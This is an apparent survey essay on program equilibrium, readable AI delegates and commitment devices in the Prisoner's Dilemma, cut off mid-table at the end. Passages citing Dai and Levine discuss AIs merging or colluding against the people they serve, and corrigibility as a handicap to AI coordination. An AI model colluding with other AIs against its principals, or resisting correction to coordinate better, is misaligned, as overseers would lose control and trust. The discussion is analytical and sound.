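# Inspectable AI delegates negotiating for people whose own minds cannot be read

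## Cooperation by reading source code, and why people are left out

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates and makes binding moves for a person, called its principal. Interest in such delegates comes partly from a result in game theory. Two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate in situations where self-interested players normally would not, because each can make its cooperation depend on what the other's code will do. People have no source code to show, so a person who deals with a readable AI system starts at a disadvantage. One possible remedy is to hand the decision to a delegate that the AI system can read.

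### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. A person and an AI system meet only once, and each must choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of disk space, where cooperating means opening one's own space to the other side and defecting means keeping it closed. Each side does best when it uses the other's space and shares none of its own. In the table, the first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the AI system's.

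| | AI system cooperates | AI system defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Person defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system cooperates, the person gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If it defects, the person gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection gives the person more in both cases, so it dominates cooperation. The AI system faces the same payoffs, so both sides defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

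Talking beforehand does not help. Even if the person sincerely promises to cooperate and the AI system believes the promise, the system still gets 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. The temptation to defect goes away only if each side's cooperation depends on the other's. Repeated dealings often create that dependence, because a cheated partner can retaliate next time, and courts can create it too, but players who meet only once and have no enforcer lack both.

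### Programs that read programs

In Tennenholtz's program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. Each program reads the other's text and then outputs a move, so each player's move can depend on the other's program. The idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare goes back to John von Neumann's early work on computers. The moves still take effect at the same moment, as in the ordinary game.

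A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. With two players, U₁(p, q) is the first player's payoff when program p meets program q. The pair (p, q) is a program equilibrium if no alternative program p′ makes U₁(p′, q) larger than U₁(p, q) and the same holds for the second player. This is a Nash equilibrium in which players choose programs instead of moves. The definition requires every program to stop and produce a move whatever it reads, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a simple programming language without loops.

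The simplest program that achieves cooperation fits in one line. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Later writers call it CliqueBot. When both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 2.

Neither player can do better by switching to another program. Any other program, even one that differs by a single space, fails the comparison, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. This rules out the payoff of 3, which requires a cooperating opponent. The player who switched gets 0 if the new program cooperates, 1 if it defects, and something in between if it randomizes, all less than the 2 from staying with CliqueBot.

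Tennenholtz also proved a much more general theorem. Any combination of strategies, including randomized ones, can occur in a program equilibrium as long as each player gets at least their threat point, which is the most they can get when everyone else tries to hold their payoff down. In the table, the threat point is 1 for both sides, because the worst an opponent can do is defect. The theorem therefore allows some lopsided arrangements. For example, if the person always cooperates and the AI system cooperates with probability 0.6, the person averages 1.2 and the AI system 2.4. Programs that play these odds with each other and defect against any other program are in equilibrium, because a player who submits a different program gets at most 1.

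Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs which always defect are still a program equilibrium. Readable code makes cooperation stable once both sides have chosen it, but it does not ensure that they choose it or determine the terms.

CliqueBot is impractical. It refuses to cooperate with a program that behaves identically but is formatted differently or written in another language, as Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI Safety*. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) call the exact-copy trick "fairly trivial" and study programs that cooperate when they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Those programs can work with a much wider range of partners, but they still need to read the partner's source code.

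### What a person cannot show

A person's decision procedure is not legible, meaning others cannot read and check it before it acts. If the person from the table plays against an AI system that runs CliqueBot, the comparison fails because the person has no program to submit, and the AI system defects. The person then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. The person's good intentions don't change the AI system's move, because nothing in its input reflects them.

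A program that looks for proof that its opponent will cooperate gives the same result. Critch and colleagues observe that such a program will not reward an opponent written in "spaghetti code", meaning code too tangled to analyze, even if it would have cooperated. A human brain is far harder to analyze than badly written software.

The person could write the CliqueBot rule on a sheet of paper and sign it, but the signed rule would only describe what the person intends to do. In a program game, reading the other side's text is informative because that same text produces the action. The person still chooses after signing, when defecting against a cooperator would yield a payoff of 3, and may have a change of mind even without planning one. Even a person who signs sincerely therefore cannot prove what the later choice will be.

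People have substitutes for reading source code. Levine lists tone of voice, body language and facial expression, which partly reveal someone's intentions, and costlier devices such as contracts, treaties and audits. These work well enough to run an economy, but they rely heavily on repeated contact or an outside enforcer, and the one-shot game has neither. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, accordingly describe the commitment and coordination that come from reading source code as "unavailable to humans".

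Human organizations are only partly left out, because an organization can bind itself, to a degree, by a text that outsiders can inspect. Critch and colleagues note that one company can read another's bylaws, and Duclaux and colleagues count bylaws and constitutions among the "programs" that their theory covers. But people still have to interpret the bylaws and carry them out, and an individual who negotiates alone has no bylaws.

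The AI systems that people use today are not very legible either. They run on neural networks with hundreds of billions of numerical parameters, and Hadfield and Koh call the workings of these networks "still largely mysterious". Anyone can copy a system's parameters, if its owner allows it, without learning what the system will do in a negotiation. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, expected that computer systems could become much better than humans at making their workings legible, but considered the extreme transparency in their own model beyond the systems of the time. The advantage of AI systems over people is therefore mostly a prospect, based on engineers' ability to redesign software to make it easier to read, which nobody can do to a person.

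### Cheap coordination among AIs

If the prospect comes true, people lose a few good bargains and may also lose a protection that some writers have counted on.

The economist Robin Hanson set out the hopeful view in a blog post, *Prefer Law To Values* (2009), which disputed the common opinion that the most important thing about future robots is that they have the right values. He compared choosing future robots to choosing a country to live in. Someone who has to emigrate looks for a place where they can trade and where theft and violence are under control, rather than checking how the locals answer surveys about values. Later, when robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice would be more like choosing a country to retire in, because people would have few skills to sell and would mainly need others to respect their property. Hanson hoped that the robots would keep the peace among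 themselves with the same law they applied to people, so that human savings could buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

The phrase "the same law" is important because if robots need property law for their own dealings, they have a reason to maintain it, and that law can also protect people.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, disputed this step in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). Dai thinks that AIs will probably coordinate with each other more easily and on a larger scale than humans can. For example, two AIs might each have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the AI prefers it. They could combine their functions and merge into a single agent that pursues the compromise, leaving no disputes between them for a court to settle. AIs that can do this don't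 need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone laws that protect people, so Dai concludes that working to preserve today's legal institutions for Hanson's reason would probably be futile.

The argument is short and informal, and its premise is open to doubt. A skeptical forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* (2023), objects that advanced AIs may well have no explicit utility functions to merge. It also compares AIs reading each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans, where the data would be available but nobody could interpret it. Dai replied in the discussion that merging does not require utility functions, because AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values are a compromise, and that this would probably be far easier for them than anything comparable is for humans. This answers the objection about utility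 functions but is a weaker reply to the MRI comparison, since each AI would still have to verify that the successor embodies the compromise. Dai (2025), in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still lists high coordination ability among the risks of a world with very advanced AI, because it could concentrate resources and power.

Neither side offers a model or an experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown. If merging takes too many resources or turns out to be incomplete, AIs will still need rules among themselves, and Hanson's hope becomes more plausible. But Dai's conclusion does not depend on full merging. It holds if AIs can settle most of their disputes by a method that people cannot use, such as conditional cooperation through readable code. Levine adds that AI agents that are transparent to each other could collude against the people they work for, in ways that those people can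 neither match nor detect.

### Letting a readable delegate make the move

Under the proposal, the person picks a delegate to play in their place, gives it control of the disk space or whatever else is at stake, and lets the AI system read it. If the delegate and the AI system both run CliqueBot, their texts match and each side gets 2. The AI system still cannot read the person's mind, but it only has to read the delegate.

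In a sense, delegation was always part of the theory. The players in Tennenholtz's paper are human programmers, and its motivating case is software that acts for a user, such as the simple agents that place bids on eBay. Hadfield and Koh trace the older idea of delegation as a bargaining tactic to the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw in 1960 that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent with different incentives, such as one who is less desperate for a deal. With an AI delegate, the other side may also be able to inspect the agent directly.

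What the program game does is assume away the difficulties. A submitted program in the model cannot be withdrawn, its text is open, its author knows what it does, and the text on display is the text that runs. For a real person with a real delegate, each of these becomes a requirement:

- The handover must bind. If the person can take back control after the AI system has committed itself to cooperating, the person can defect and collect 3 while the AI system gets 0. An AI system that foresees this will defect from the start, and both sides are back at 1.
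- The AI system must be able to read the delegate well enough to tell what it will do. An unreadable delegate leaves the AI system where it was when it faced the person.
- The delegate must be faithful, meaning that its choices match what the person wants. A delegate could be binding and perfectly readable and still settle for the lopsided deal worth 1.2 when 2 was available. The AI system, which gets 2.4 from that deal, has no reason to object.
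- Each side must be able to check the links it relies on. The AI system needs evidence that the handover is real and that the code it has read is the code that will act. The person needs evidence that the delegate is faithful, and also that the AI system's own code is genuine.

Binding and faithfulness conflict. A person who is unsure of the delegate will want to keep the power to overrule it, and an AI system that sees this power has less reason to rely on the delegate's code. Dai's 2019 post describes a similar conflict for AI systems in general. An AI that lets a human shut it down or change how it functions seems unable to merge with one that does not, so keeping it under human control also makes it a less useful partner for other AIs.

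## What binds the person to the delegate

A handover binds a person if nothing they do can change the move once the AI system has committed itself. A signed promise does not bind them, because they still control the disk space and can close it. The most direct remedy is to remove that control, and Wei Dai described a simple game in which both sides give it up.

### A machine that both sides build

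Dai's game adds a construction service that both players trust. It runs in three steps:

1. Each player sends the service the text of a program. The service builds one machine for each distinct text it receives, so two identical texts produce a single shared machine.
2. Each player may transfer resources to the machine built from their text. The machine then makes all of that player's moves.
3. The machines, along with any player who kept their resources, play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

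Suppose the person and the AI system agree beforehand on the text of a joint program. If both players transfer their disk space to the program, it cooperates for both. Otherwise it defects with whatever disk space it holds. When both players send this text and make the transfer, each gets a payoff of 2.

Neither the person nor the AI system can do better by changing strategy alone. If the person sends the joint program but keeps the disk space, the machine defects on the AI system's behalf, and the person gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. If the person sends a different text, the service builds two machines. The one holding the AI system's disk space has received nothing from the person, so it defects, and the person again gets at most 1. The same is true for the AI system. Transferring the disk space is also safe, because if the other side holds back, the machine defects and the player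 who transferred gets the same as they would have by keeping the space and defecting.

The AI system never needs to read the person's mind. It needs to check which text the person sent, that the machine runs this text, and that the disk space has been transferred. These are facts about a machine and a disk, and the person's character and later regrets don't affect them. The person doesn't have to understand the AI system's neural network either.

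Dai called the technology behind the game "secure joint construction". Two AIs would bargain over a joint decision procedure, build a new machine to run it while each watched the construction, transfer everything they controlled to that machine, and shut down. Dai conjectured that AIs that could do this could achieve the same cooperation as AIs that read each other's source code. Two AIs that can read each other's code would probably both switch to one agreed procedure, which would in effect make them a single machine in two places.

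Like Tennenholtz's game, this one is limited in that the players must agree on a text beforehand and mutual defection is still an equilibrium. It also relies on a trusted service, which is a large assumption. Two AIs might replace the service by monitoring each other's work, but a person would have to rely on experts or on attestation, which is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a particular program is running on a particular machine.

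Instead of using a shared machine, a person can transfer the disk space to a separate delegate, which the AI system reads before it chooses. In both versions, the deal depends on how much the person has actually given up. An AI can hand over everything and shut down, but a person can still act after the transfer.

### What stays with the person

Disk space is easy to transfer, since changing a password may be enough. Labour is harder, because a person who has promised a month's work still decides each morning whether to do it. A secret ballot leaves no evidence of how someone voted, so a machine can't check whether the person voted as promised. Goodwill can't be transferred at all, because it depends on later choices. The AI system may want the person to recommend it to others next year, or not to campaign against it, and the person can't hand over those choices today.

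A person can also undo a complete transfer by using powers they kept. Suppose the joint machine has cooperated for both sides, so that each has 2, but the person still has an old password to the AI system's disk. By using it, the person gains 1 and the AI system loses 2. The payoffs are then 3 and 0, the same as if the person had defected against a cooperator. An AI system that suspects the person has such a password will keep its disk space and defect, however well the machine works.

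If the person profits from using a retained power and the AI system loses h when they do, the AI system gets 2 − h from cooperating. This is more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection only when h is less than 1. The AI system can therefore accept minor retained powers, such as the ability to write a rude review, but not major ones.

A person can threaten to use a power even if using it would hurt them too, and even though a selfish person would never carry out the threat. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. The less reasonable a person seems, the greater the risk to the AI system from powers that a reasonable person wouldn't use, and the system can't look inside the person's mind to check how reasonable they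 are.

A deposit can cover some of these powers indirectly. The person might leave money with the machine, which returns it when the promised work is done. This works for labour that a machine can inspect, such as writing software that has to pass a test. It doesn't work for a secret vote, and it works poorly for goodwill, which has no clear standard or end date.

### Agents who cannot change their instructions

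Economists studied binding through agents long before anyone proposed program games. Schelling's essay starts from the paradox that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by giving up freedom of choice. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000 could send an agent whose board of directors has authorized only $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The tactic works only if the other side can see the instructions and they are very hard to change. It is risky because if the seller has committed just as firmly to $19,000, no sale is possible.

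Schelling was mainly interested in how a bargainer gets a larger share. The person in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead needs to give the AI system a reason to cooperate. A fixed instruction can't do that, so the agent's instructions have to depend on what the other side does. If the agent must cooperate whatever happens, the AI system gets 3 by defecting and the person gets 0. If the agent must defect, both get 1.

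Pay can create that dependence when the agents are human. Polo and Tedeschi, in *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games*, set out the usual assumptions. Each of two principals offers their own agent a contract that sets the agent's pay for every combination of the two agents' actions. The contracts become public, the agents act, everyone observes the actions, and the principals pay. Everyone knows everyone else's payoffs from the start, and nobody can change a contract once it is public.

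In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each contract could reward the agent for making the same move as the other agent. If both agents expect cooperation, both cooperate. A principal who offers a contract that rewards defection gains nothing, because the other agent sees the contract, expects defection and defects too. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when the contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto optimal outcome, meaning one that nobody can improve on without making someone else worse off, can be the only equilibrium of the delegation game in which all threats and promises are believable. The paper illustrates this with two firms that choose how much to produce. Polo and Tedeschi later extended the range of possible outcomes to all those that give each principal at least what they could secure alone.

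In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues left out pay and studied commitment devices in general. A device is anything that picks a player's move according to which device the opponent has chosen, so it could be an agent, a newspaper advertisement or a program. One of their examples is a divorce with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can appear in person or hire a lawyer, and each lawyer knows the other's type. A tough lawyer always acts aggressively, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with other flexible lawyers and acts aggressively against everyone else, including a spouse who appears alone. With these payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice. If the other spouse also hires one, it yields a payoff of 2, while the other choices yield at most 1. The spouses only have to know which lawyer they face and don't have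 to read each other's minds.

Conditional promises can go wrong if they refer to each other's final moves. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid such loops by letting each device respond only to the opponent's choice of device and requiring it to name a definite move for every device it might meet. AI delegates need the same restrictions, because two delegates that are both told to "do whatever the other delegate does" have no definite move to make.

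Their main result is a folk theorem, meaning a proof that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. For any finite game between two players who know each other's payoffs, one set of devices has equilibria that reach every feasible outcome in which both players get at least their threat point. This goes beyond Tennenholtz's theorem because it includes shared lotteries. For example, suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market. If one enters alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both enter, each gets 1, and if neither enters, both get 0. When the firms randomize independently, the best equal result is an average of about 2.8 each, because sometimes both enter and sometimes neither does. If a fair coin toss decides which firm enters, each averages 5. The devices produce the toss by combining random numbers submitted by each player, so neither can bias the result.

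The commitments in this theorem are voluntary, since either player can decline them and play the original game in person. A person with an AI delegate has that option too, although its payoff is only 1. The theorem also requires the players to coordinate closely, because if they name even slightly different plans, each device falls back on holding down the other player's payoff.

### Secret instructions

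These results all assume that each side can see the other's commitment, and the reasoning fails if the contracts are secret. A principal could publicly promise a contract that rewards matching and privately pay the agent to defect. The other agent can't react to a change it doesn't see, so it keeps cooperating, and the principal gets a payoff of 3. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody relies on the promised contract.

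Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that secret contracts can't commit the principal when two things are common knowledge: some contract fully solves the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. The equilibrium outcomes are then the same as without agents. Secret contracts therefore change nothing in a game with only one Nash equilibrium, as Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. The Prisoner's Dilemma is such a game, so both sides get a payoff of 1.

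Katz added that real employment relations typically violate these conditions. A firm may have to structure its manager's pay to encourage hard work or share risk, and that pay can also commit the firm as a side effect, even if its terms are secret. This side effect is weaker with an obedient AI delegate, which needs no wages and does not dislike effort. Its principal has no independent reason to give it one set of instructions over another, so secret instructions would commit the principal to very little.

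Hiring an agent can still carry information. Koçkesen and Ok study a bargaining game in which one player makes a low or a high offer. If the responder accepts, a low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, and a high offer reverses the amounts. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept a low offer, since $1 is better than nothing. But if the responder pays for an agent, under a contract that the proposer can't see, the proposer can reason that nobody would pay for an agent just to accept low offers, conclude that the agent has orders to reject them, and make a high offer. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, also describe cases in which unseen delegation helps, depending among other things on whether the game repeats and how likely the other side is to find out.

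The bargaining example works because the game has a second Nash equilibrium that is better for the responder, and hiring a delegate points towards it. The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has no second equilibrium, so an AI system that knows only that the person has sent some delegate should still expect that delegate to defect.

Full disclosure may not be necessary, though. *Observable Strategies, Commitments, and Contracts* (Wärneryd, 2014) uses the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Players can't respond to every possible rule, because for any list of rules someone can define a new one that isn't on it. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by allowing only rules that can be written as programs. Wärneryd instead lets players see only which of two classes the other's rule belongs to. One class might contain "always cooperate" and "cooperate only with members of this class", and the other everything else.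 Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, although neither player knows exactly which rule the other has chosen. The AI system therefore has to learn what the delegate will do to a cooperator, but not the rest of the delegate's instructions.

### Observation with errors

Even public commitments may fail if the other side sees them imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of committing first disappears when the second player's observation is even slightly noisy.

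In the running example, suppose the person can either hand over to a delegate that cooperates exactly when the AI system does, or keep control and defect. The AI system sees which of these has happened, but 1 time in 100 it sees the wrong one. If the AI system is certain that the person will hand over, it will treat seeing no handover as an error and cooperate anyway. The person can predict this, keep control and collect 3, so a certain handover is not an equilibrium. If neither side randomizes, the only equilibrium is that the person keeps control and the AI system defects.

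van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out randomized strategies. When players can randomize, another equilibrium stays close to the result with perfect observation. In the running example, the person hands over 99 times in 100. The AI system always cooperates when it sees a handover and cooperates about 49 times in 100 when it sees none, because a missing handover is then equally likely to be real or an error. The person averages about 1.99 and the AI system 1.98, so the noise costs each of them very little.

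Both equilibria exist, but it is an open question which one players would reach. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 120 economics students in a game similar to Bagwell's. Twenty students in each of three groups moved first and could commit to an action that paid off only if the second player responded to it. With a 1% error rate, 13 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. Most first movers therefore came to commit despite the errors, although it took practice when errors were frequent.

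Theoretical work on learning is less encouraging. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several ways players might adjust their behaviour over time. Only one always led to the outcome with commitment, and in typical cases the players ended up without it even as the noise became vanishingly small. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved that when observation is slightly noisy, almost all games still have an equilibrium with an outcome close to one that is stable under perfect observation, but the result does not guarantee that players will reach it.

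Looking may also cost something. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if observing the first player's action has even a small cost, the equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if the action were invisible. If the AI system is sure what it will find, it has no reason to look, and if it doesn't look, the person has no reason to hand over. Commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. This may explain the students' success, and it is a reason to be careful about applying their results to AI systems that calculate more exactly.

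Secure joint construction avoids much of the difficulty, because Bagwell's argument depends on a second player who can reinterpret the evidence after seeing it, and the joint program can't. If it detects no transfer from the person, it defects, even if an error is the more likely explanation. The AI system also can't send a more forgiving program, because a different text would produce a separate machine and end the cooperation. With a 1% error rate, a person who transfers the disk space gets about 1.99 and a person who keeps it gets about 1.02. Noise does the most damage when only the person is bound and the AI system decides afterwards.

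### The price of a change of mind

So far the person has either given up control of the delegate or kept it. Real handovers will often fall in between, because the person may still know an administrator's password, have a friend at the company that hosts the delegate, or be able to persuade a court to intervene. Here, recall means taking back control after the AI system has relied on the delegate, and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds.

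Suppose the person always attempts a recall. If the AI system cooperates, it gets 0 when the recall succeeds and 2 when it fails, an average of 2(1 − q). If it defects, it gets 1, because the delegate defects in return. Cooperating is therefore better only if q is below one half. If an attempt carries no penalty, it is always worth making for the person, who gets 3 with probability q and 2 otherwise, an average of 2 + q.

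| Chance that recall succeeds (q) | AI system's average if it cooperates | Person's average if the AI system cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9 |

An imperfect lock therefore doesn't have to prevent a deal. At q = 0.4 the AI system still gains by cooperating, but the person takes twice as much from the bargain. An AI system with any bargaining power would ask for better terms or a better lock. If q is above one half, the AI system refuses to cooperate, so the person gains nothing from being able to cheat.

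The AI system's expected payoff is higher if the person might not attempt recall. If they attempt it with probability a, the expected payoff is 2(1 − aq), so even a recall that always succeeds is tolerable when a is below one half. But a depends on the person's intentions, which the AI system can't read, so relying on a low value of a brings back the problem the delegate was meant to remove.

A bond removes the need to guess. The person deposits an amount b, in the same units as the payoffs, and forfeits it on any attempt at recall. An attempt then yields 2 + q − b, compared with 2 for leaving the delegate alone, so a selfish person won't attempt recall if b is greater than q. Because q can't exceed 1, a bond slightly above 1 is enough even if recall is certain to work. The bond must be larger if some attempts go undetected. For example, if q = 0.4 and the system detects only half of all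 attempts, the bond must exceed 0.8. If the person forfeits the bond only when recall succeeds, the bond must exceed 1 whatever q is.

Someone has to hold the bond, and Schelling explained how a holder can be bought off. Suppose the house buyer bets a third party $5,000 that the price will not go above $16,000. The buyer will never pay more while the bet stands, so the third party expects to earn nothing from it and has reason to cancel it if the seller offers even a small sum. Similarly, the holder of a recall bond earns nothing unless the person recalls the delegate, and the person could offer the holder a share of the gains from a recall in exchange for ignoring it. Schelling suggested betting with so many people that nobody could bargain with all of them, or using institutions whose business depends on never renegotiating. If a program destroyed the bond automatically after a recall,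 there would be no holder to bribe.

Where the forfeited money goes also affects behaviour. Paying it to the AI system compensates the system as the victim, but also gives it a reason to report attempts that never happened. Destroying the money removes that incentive, but an honest person still loses the bond in a false alarm. With a bond of 1 and false alarms in 5% of deals, the honest person averages 1.95, still far better than 1.

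Economists had argued that secret renegotiation destroys commitment, just as secret contracts do. In a related result about human agents, Polo and Tedeschi proved that the full range of outcomes remains achievable despite renegotiation if side payments between principal and agent waste some money and the waste grows with the payment. The waste can be arbitrarily small, because the principals can write the original contract so that any move away from the agreed outcome would require a costly side payment. Changing a program's instructions may require no side payment, so for a software delegate the bond has to make the change costly.

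This assumes a selfish person whose gain from recall is the difference between 3 and 2. Someone who acts out of anger, or who has discovered that the delegate is about to do something terrible, may ignore the bond. In the second case, most people would want the recall to succeed.

### Keeping the power to correct a delegate

A corrigible AI lets a person correct it or shut it down. People have good reason to want a corrigible delegate, since it may misunderstand them or contain a flaw nobody noticed. But when a person can reprogram the delegate at will, q equals 1. Without a bond, an AI system that cooperates with such a delegate expects a payoff of 0.

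In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that corrigible AIs would have trouble merging with other AIs when they are not all corrigible in the same way. Dai saw this as a reason for pessimism about particular safety methods, because the ability to coordinate is probably an important part of what makes an AI competitive. The post contains no formal model, and the conflict between control and coordination is sharper for some kinds of control than for others.

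The power to redirect a delegate is the most damaging, because it can turn cooperation into defection. The power to stop it may do much less harm. Suppose the joint machine has a switch that returns both sides' disk space before either has used the other's. After a stop, both sides defect and get 1. Otherwise the AI system expects 2, so it never does worse than it would have without the deal. A selfish person has no reason to press the switch, since that would cut their payoff from 2 to 1, but can still press it if the machine is about to do something worse. Both sides accept the same form of outside control, which fits Dai's qualification about AIs that are corrigible in the same way.

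A switch that cancels the deal works only while the deal can be reversed, and nobody can take back data that the other side has already copied. The person can also use the switch as a threat, because pressing it lowers the AI system's payoff by 1. The switch doesn't repair a faulty delegate, so the person can escape the fault only by giving up the deal.

A narrow mandate limits the possible damage. If the delegate controls only one disk for one transaction and has no access to the person's other property, little is lost if it fails. But the person keeps everything else, including any powers they could use against the AI system. Partial commitments can also backfire. *The Limits of Commitment*, by Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, studies a leader who can commit only to a set of actions and chooses within the set later. When the available sets are neighbouring ranges, such as "between 10 and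 20 units", the leader's payoff lies between the payoffs from no commitment and full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can end up worse off than in the worst case without any commitment. A mandate should therefore cover every action that could undo the deal, and should be kept narrow by putting little at stake.

A delegate with an expiry date can work as long as the AI system's commitment ends at the same time. Suppose cooperation is worth 2 to each side over ten days, and the person regains control after eight. If the AI system has to keep its disk space open for all ten days, the person can defect for the last two, and the AI system gets 1.6. That is still more than the 1 it would get if both sides defected throughout, but it would refuse if control returned before the end of day five. If both commitments end on day eight, both sides defect afterwards and each gets 1.8. Schelling's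 board of directors could likewise meet again after a few months, but by then the sale was over.

The compromise that gives up the least is to let the person recall the delegate only until the counterpart relies on the deal. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* supports this with a model of two competing firms. The owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge at the start of competition. The contracts still keep their strategic value, and the possible outcomes include the one that maximizes the firms' joint profit. In Dai's game, the corresponding moment comes when both players have transferred their resources. Before then, the person can test the delegate, rewrite its instructions or call off the arrangement without harming the AI system, which has not yet given anything up.

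For this to work, both sides must agree on exactly when reliance begins, and the AI system must have confirmation that the version it examined is final. The person must find any faults before reliance begins. Some faults appear only when the delegate meets a counterpart the person did not anticipate, and by then the person can no longer correct them.

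## What it takes to read a delegate

Even if the person can never recall the delegate, the AI system has no reason to cooperate unless it can tell what the delegate will do. People call software "inspectable" in at least three senses:

- The text is available, so the AI system can open the file and see every instruction or number in it.
- The behaviour is predictable, so the AI system can work out which move the delegate will make in a particular encounter.
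- A property is provable, so the AI system can establish a general fact about the delegate, such as "it cooperates if you do".

A delegate can be inspectable in one sense and not in another. The best-studied example is a program of about five lines. One of its important properties is easy to prove, but most experts wrongly predict what it will do.

### A program that looks for proof

Critch and colleagues describe a program called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It reads the other program's source code, then checks whether any string of text up to a fixed length k is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

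DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, as long as its rules of proof allow it to prove only true statements. If proofs can be at most k = 10 characters long, no useful proof fits, so DupocBot defects even against a program that always cooperates. A limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for a proof about a program that simple.

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both copies find a proof and cooperate if k is large enough. This outcome is much harder to predict. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so the proof seems to need another proof inside it, and so on forever. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both copies would defect.

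The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that if a certain statement has a proof, then the statement is true. The theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both copies cooperate". If it has a short enough proof, both copies find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The argument avoids the endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself:

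1. Let S be the sentence "If S has a proof, both copies cooperate."
2. Suppose S has a proof. Then the system can also prove that S has a proof, and from these two facts it can prove that both copies cooperate.
3. When the copies find a proof that both cooperate, their code makes them cooperate. So if S has a proof, both copies cooperate.
4. Step 3 is exactly what S says, so the argument so far is a proof of S. Since S has a proof, both copies cooperate.

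Two DupocBots are also a program equilibrium, because no program can get 3 against DupocBot. The two programs don't have to be identical. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues studied a version without a length limit, called FairBot, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*. Two FairBots cooperate even if they were written in different programming languages or use somewhat different axioms, whereas CliqueBot would defect then. The person's delegate and the AI system could therefore come from builders who never agreed on the exact source code.

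Searching for a proof by trying strings in alphabetical order is impractically slow, because the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. A person could therefore deposit a proof along with the delegate, so the AI system only has to check it.

AI is also making such proofs easier to find. Duclaux and colleagues rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The result settles 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs.

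### Small changes that reverse the outcome

CupodBot, by contrast, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. It never defects against a cooperator, but two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other, because "both defect" is now the self-fulfilling statement. With k = 10 they find no proof and cooperate, so better reading turns their cooperation into defection. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first move from rules like CupodBot's to rules like DupocBot's. The same advice applies to a person choosing a delegate.

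Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, and Duclaux and colleagues have now solved the problem. If someone swaps "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof, the result is another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns DupocBot's code into CupodBot's, so the two programs must make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. In the running example, the payoffs are as follows, with the person's first:

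| | AI system submits DupocBot | AI system submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| Person submits DupocBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
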